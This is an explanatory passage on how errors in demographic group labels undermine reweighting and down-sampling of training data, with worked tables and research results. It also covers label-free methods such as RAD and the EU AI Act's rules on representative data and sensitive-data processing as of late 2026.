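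Error rates can be high. In C4, native speakers found features of African American English in only 23% of the texts whose dialect labels the classifier was most confident about, so high confidence does not replace checking a sample by hand. Human labels can also be wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, cite a study in which up to 40% of human labels for images were wrong, and they suspect that group labels have similar error rates. However, that study measured labels for what an image shows, so it is only a rough guide to errors about people's gender or age.

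Díaz and colleagues add that existing tools mostly suit English and Western data. The scarcest groups in a dataset may therefore also be the hardest to label.

### How a 10% error halves the correction

Suppose a corpus has 900 documents from group A and 100 from group B, and a classifier mislabels 10% of each. It labels 90 documents from B and 90 from A as B, so only half of the 180 documents labeled B are from B.

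To give the groups equal influence, the developer weights each document marked B by 0.5/0.18, or 2.78, and each document marked A by 0.5/0.82, or 0.61. Half of the extra weight goes to A's documents that were mislabeled as B. B's real share of the influence rises from 10% to only 25.6%, although the developer calculates 50% from the labels.

| Share of each group mislabelled | Documents marked B | Of these, really B | B's real share after weighting |
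|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100% | 50% |
| 1% | 108 | 92% | 46% |
| 5% | 140 | 68% | 34% |
| 10% | 180 | 50% | 26% |
| 20% | 260 | 31% | 17% |

The problem is worse for rarer groups. If only 10 of the 1,000 documents came from B, a classifier with a 10% error rate would label 108 documents as B, and nine of those labels would be correct. Weighting by these labels would raise B's real share from 1% to about 4%.

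A developer who knows the error rate can correct the count. If b is the true number of B documents, the classifier should mark 0.9 × b + 0.1 × (1,000 − b) as B, and setting this equal to 180 gives b = 100. But the calculation doesn't identify those 100 documents. Larger weights can't solve this either, because even if the developer discarded every document marked A, half of the remaining 180 would still be A's.

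The example assumes the errors are random. A real dialect classifier is more likely to miss B authors who write like A, so the extra weight goes to the documents that differ most from A's. A model trained on them may learn an exaggerated picture of how B writes. Keeping only the classifier's most confident B labels removes many of A's documents that were mislabeled as B's, but makes this exaggeration worse.

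### What wrong labels do to a trained model

Stromberg and colleagues derived a formula for a group's true share after down-sampling with wrong labels. For the 900/100 corpus, it also gives 25.6%. They proved that, in a simplified setting with unlimited data, weighting and down-sampling lose accuracy equally as label errors increase. When half the labels are wrong, they are no better than coin tosses, and neither method helps.

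They then tested this on real datasets by retraining only the last layer of a network. They randomly flipped group labels, such as gender in CelebA, but left the labels the network had to predict unchanged. The table shows worst-group accuracy with down-sampling. RAD, their own method, uses no group labels in training.

| Dataset | No correction | Classes balanced | Groups balanced, correct labels | 5% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD |
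|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 44.3% | 74.5% | 86.1% | 84.1% | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| MultiNLI | 65.4% | 65.5% | 73.2% | 68.0% | 65.3% | 68.5% |
| Coloured digits | 91.8% | 91.5% | 95.7% | 94.8% | 93.2% | 94.1% |
| Waterbirds | 87.4% | 91.4% | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.4% | 92.5% |
| CivilComments | 58.6% | 81.6% | 80.7% | 80.4% | 81.3% | 81.6% |

On CelebA, most of the improvement over 44.3% with 20% errors in the gender labels comes from balancing hair colour, which doesn't require gender labels. Correct gender labels add another 11.6 points, but only 4.3 of these remain with 20% errors. On MultiNLI, 5% errors remove about two-thirds of the benefit of group labels. Weighting gave similar results.

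Small error rates matter because the groups differ so much in size. The CelebA photographs used for retraining included about 91 blond men and 1,437 blond women. If 5% of the gender labels are wrong, about 158 people are labeled "blond man", and 45% of them are women. If 20% of the labels are wrong, women make up 80% of the people labeled "blond man".

Errors did little harm on Waterbirds because the retraining images were already balanced between land and water backgrounds. On CivilComments, the main imbalance was between toxic and harmless comments, so balancing these two classes was enough.

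Down-sampling also gave more variable results than weighting. Averaging ten models, each trained on a different random subset, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 84.1% to 87.3% when the labels were correct. When 20% of the labels were wrong, accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%, because averaging reduces the variation from random sampling but doesn't correct the labels.

### Methods that need no group labels

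If a model has learned a shortcut, its mistakes show where the shortcut fails. Just Train Twice therefore repeats the examples that a first model got wrong. RAD works similarly:

1. A simple model trains on the original data with a strong penalty on the size of its parameters. The penalty makes it rely on a few features, which are usually the shortcut.
2. RAD treats the examples this model gets wrong as the minority.
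3. The final layer of the full network then trains on all the data, with a larger weight on those examples. For CelebA, the researchers tried weights from 20 to 40.

Stromberg and colleagues report that, on several datasets, RAD does better than methods that use group labels once 5% of those labels are wrong. Down-sampling with 5% errors still did slightly better than RAD on CelebA and the coloured digits. RAD's advantage is clearer when 20% of the labels are wrong.

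The method also depends heavily on which penalty is used. The version in the table penalises the absolute sizes of the parameters, which pushes many of them to zero. Penalising their squares in the first step instead lowered worst-group accuracy to 68.4% on CelebA and to 51.2% on CivilComments, where it was worse than with no correction.

Wrong answers in the training data are a more general problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples are exceptions to a shortcut, and another 200 have the wrong answer. A first model that learns the shortcut gets all 300 wrong, so two-thirds of the extra weight goes to examples with wrong answers. In *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024), Stromberg and colleagues cite evidence that small numbers of wrong answers can severely harm such two-stage methods, and note that a simple correction doesn't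 solve the problem.

These methods also find only a single "minority", which may combine several groups, and they overlook a scarce group if the first model classifies its examples correctly. They also still need some group labels. Stromberg and colleagues chose RAD's settings with a separate, correctly labelled dataset, and how to choose them without one remains an open question. Idrissi and colleagues also used such labels to tune Just Train Twice, but in their comparison it barely beat training with no correction.

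They are even harder to apply to pre-training. Web text has no separate correct answer, so the nearest equivalent would be to repeat texts with a high loss. These would include text from scarce groups, but also garbled pages and random strings of characters.

### When several attributes matter at once

Balancing each attribute separately can leave some combinations empty. A dataset of 50 young women and 50 older men is balanced by both gender and age but contains no older women. Shahbazi and colleagues point out that pregnant people over 40 can remain scarce even in a medical dataset that samples every age equally. Fairness across such combinations is called subgroup or intersectional fairness.

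Combining attributes quickly produces tiny groups. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 documents and several unrelated yes-or-no attributes, each true of 10% of the documents, and the developer wants every combination to have equal influence.

| Attributes crossed | Combinations | Documents in the rarest | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 25 | 1,296 |
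| 3 | 8 | 10 | 125 | 467 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 | 625 | 168 |

With four attributes, a single document carries a sixteenth of the total weight. Down-sampling would keep just 16 documents.

Labelling errors also compound when attributes are combined. If a classifier mislabels 10% of documents on each of three attributes, it places about 58 documents in the rarest combination, but only about seven of them belong there. Raking avoids the most extreme weights but may leave the combinations in the wrong proportions.

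### When the categories don't fit

Even a perfect classifier can only assign people to the categories it has. Görge and colleagues used two genders, three age bands and five religions. They recognise non-binary genders but left them out for practical reasons and to allow comparison with earlier work. They call the age bands somewhat artificial. They describe the five religions as the most widespread by number of members, although Sikhs outnumber Jews worldwide.

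If the only groups are men and women, text about a non-binary person gets no extra weight and may lose influence as other texts' weights rise. A classifier that assigns gender labels from photographs has to put everyone in one of its categories, so the dataset can look fully labeled even when some people fit none of them. Díaz and colleagues note that identity terms and the ways people express gender also vary between cultures, so a list made for one country may not work in another.

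Without categories, developers could not see whether a model fails a particular group. Letting people describe themselves, choose several categories or decline to answer reduces the problem, but this is rarely possible for text that already exists. It works better for annotators and survey respondents, whom developers can ask.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose. Where applicable, the data's statistical properties must also suit the people on whom the system will be used. Developers must look for biases that could affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal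 discrimination, and take appropriate measures against them.

Under Article 10, the right mix of data depends on the system's purpose and setting. The article doesn't require groups to be equal in size or to match their population shares, and it doesn't prescribe a method. For example, a hiring system for Portugal needs data suited to applicants there, not to the EU population as a whole. Several datasets can meet the requirements together. Weighting may help a developer meet them, but a dataset with only five members of a group would be hard to call sufficiently representative of that group.

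Görge and colleagues noted in 2025 that standards and codes of practice gave little concrete guidance on finding and correcting bias in unstructured text. Partly because standards were delayed, lawmakers postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 10. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the AI part of the Digital Omnibus package of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. As of December 2026, developers don't yet have to comply with Article 10.

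### When developers may use sensitive data

Balancing groups by ethnicity or religion requires data that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects especially strictly. These "special categories" also include health, political opinions and sexual orientation. Gender and age fall under the ordinary rules for personal data. An ethnicity guessed from someone's dialect may be just as sensitive as one they stated.

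The AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk systems to use such data to detect and correct bias. The 2026 regulation replaced that provision, Article 10(5), with a new Article 4a, which also covers other AI systems and models and the organisations that use them. Unlike the postponed requirements, this permission is already in effect. It is limited to cases where the processing is "strictly necessary", and the developer must meet six conditions:

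- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective enough.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for instance by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other party receives or can access the data.
- The developer deletes the data once the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
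- Records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not have been enough.

For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a permits this work but does not require it.

The European Commission proposed a weaker test of simple necessity, but lawmakers restored the strict necessity test, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had asked for strict necessity in January 2026, according to the National Law Review.

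The deletion rule complicates reweighting, because a developer who deletes the group labels but keeps the weights can still identify documents from the scarce group by their larger weight. The developer may therefore have to delete the weights too, and would then need new labels to repeat the correction or check a later model. The ban on access by other parties also seems to make it hard for outside researchers to verify the labels.

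Strict necessity is probably easier to show for labelling a small sample than for labelling a whole corpus. A sample can be enough to measure a classifier's errors or test a finished model, but reweighting a corpus by ethnicity requires a label, or at least a guess, for every document.

A separate part of the Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* describes a proposed exception for sensitive data that ends up in training sets incidentally, whereas Article 4a covers deliberate use for bias correction. Another proposal would confirm that developers can rely on "legitimate interests", a legal basis that doesn't require consent, to process personal data for AI. These changes are not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European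 Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).
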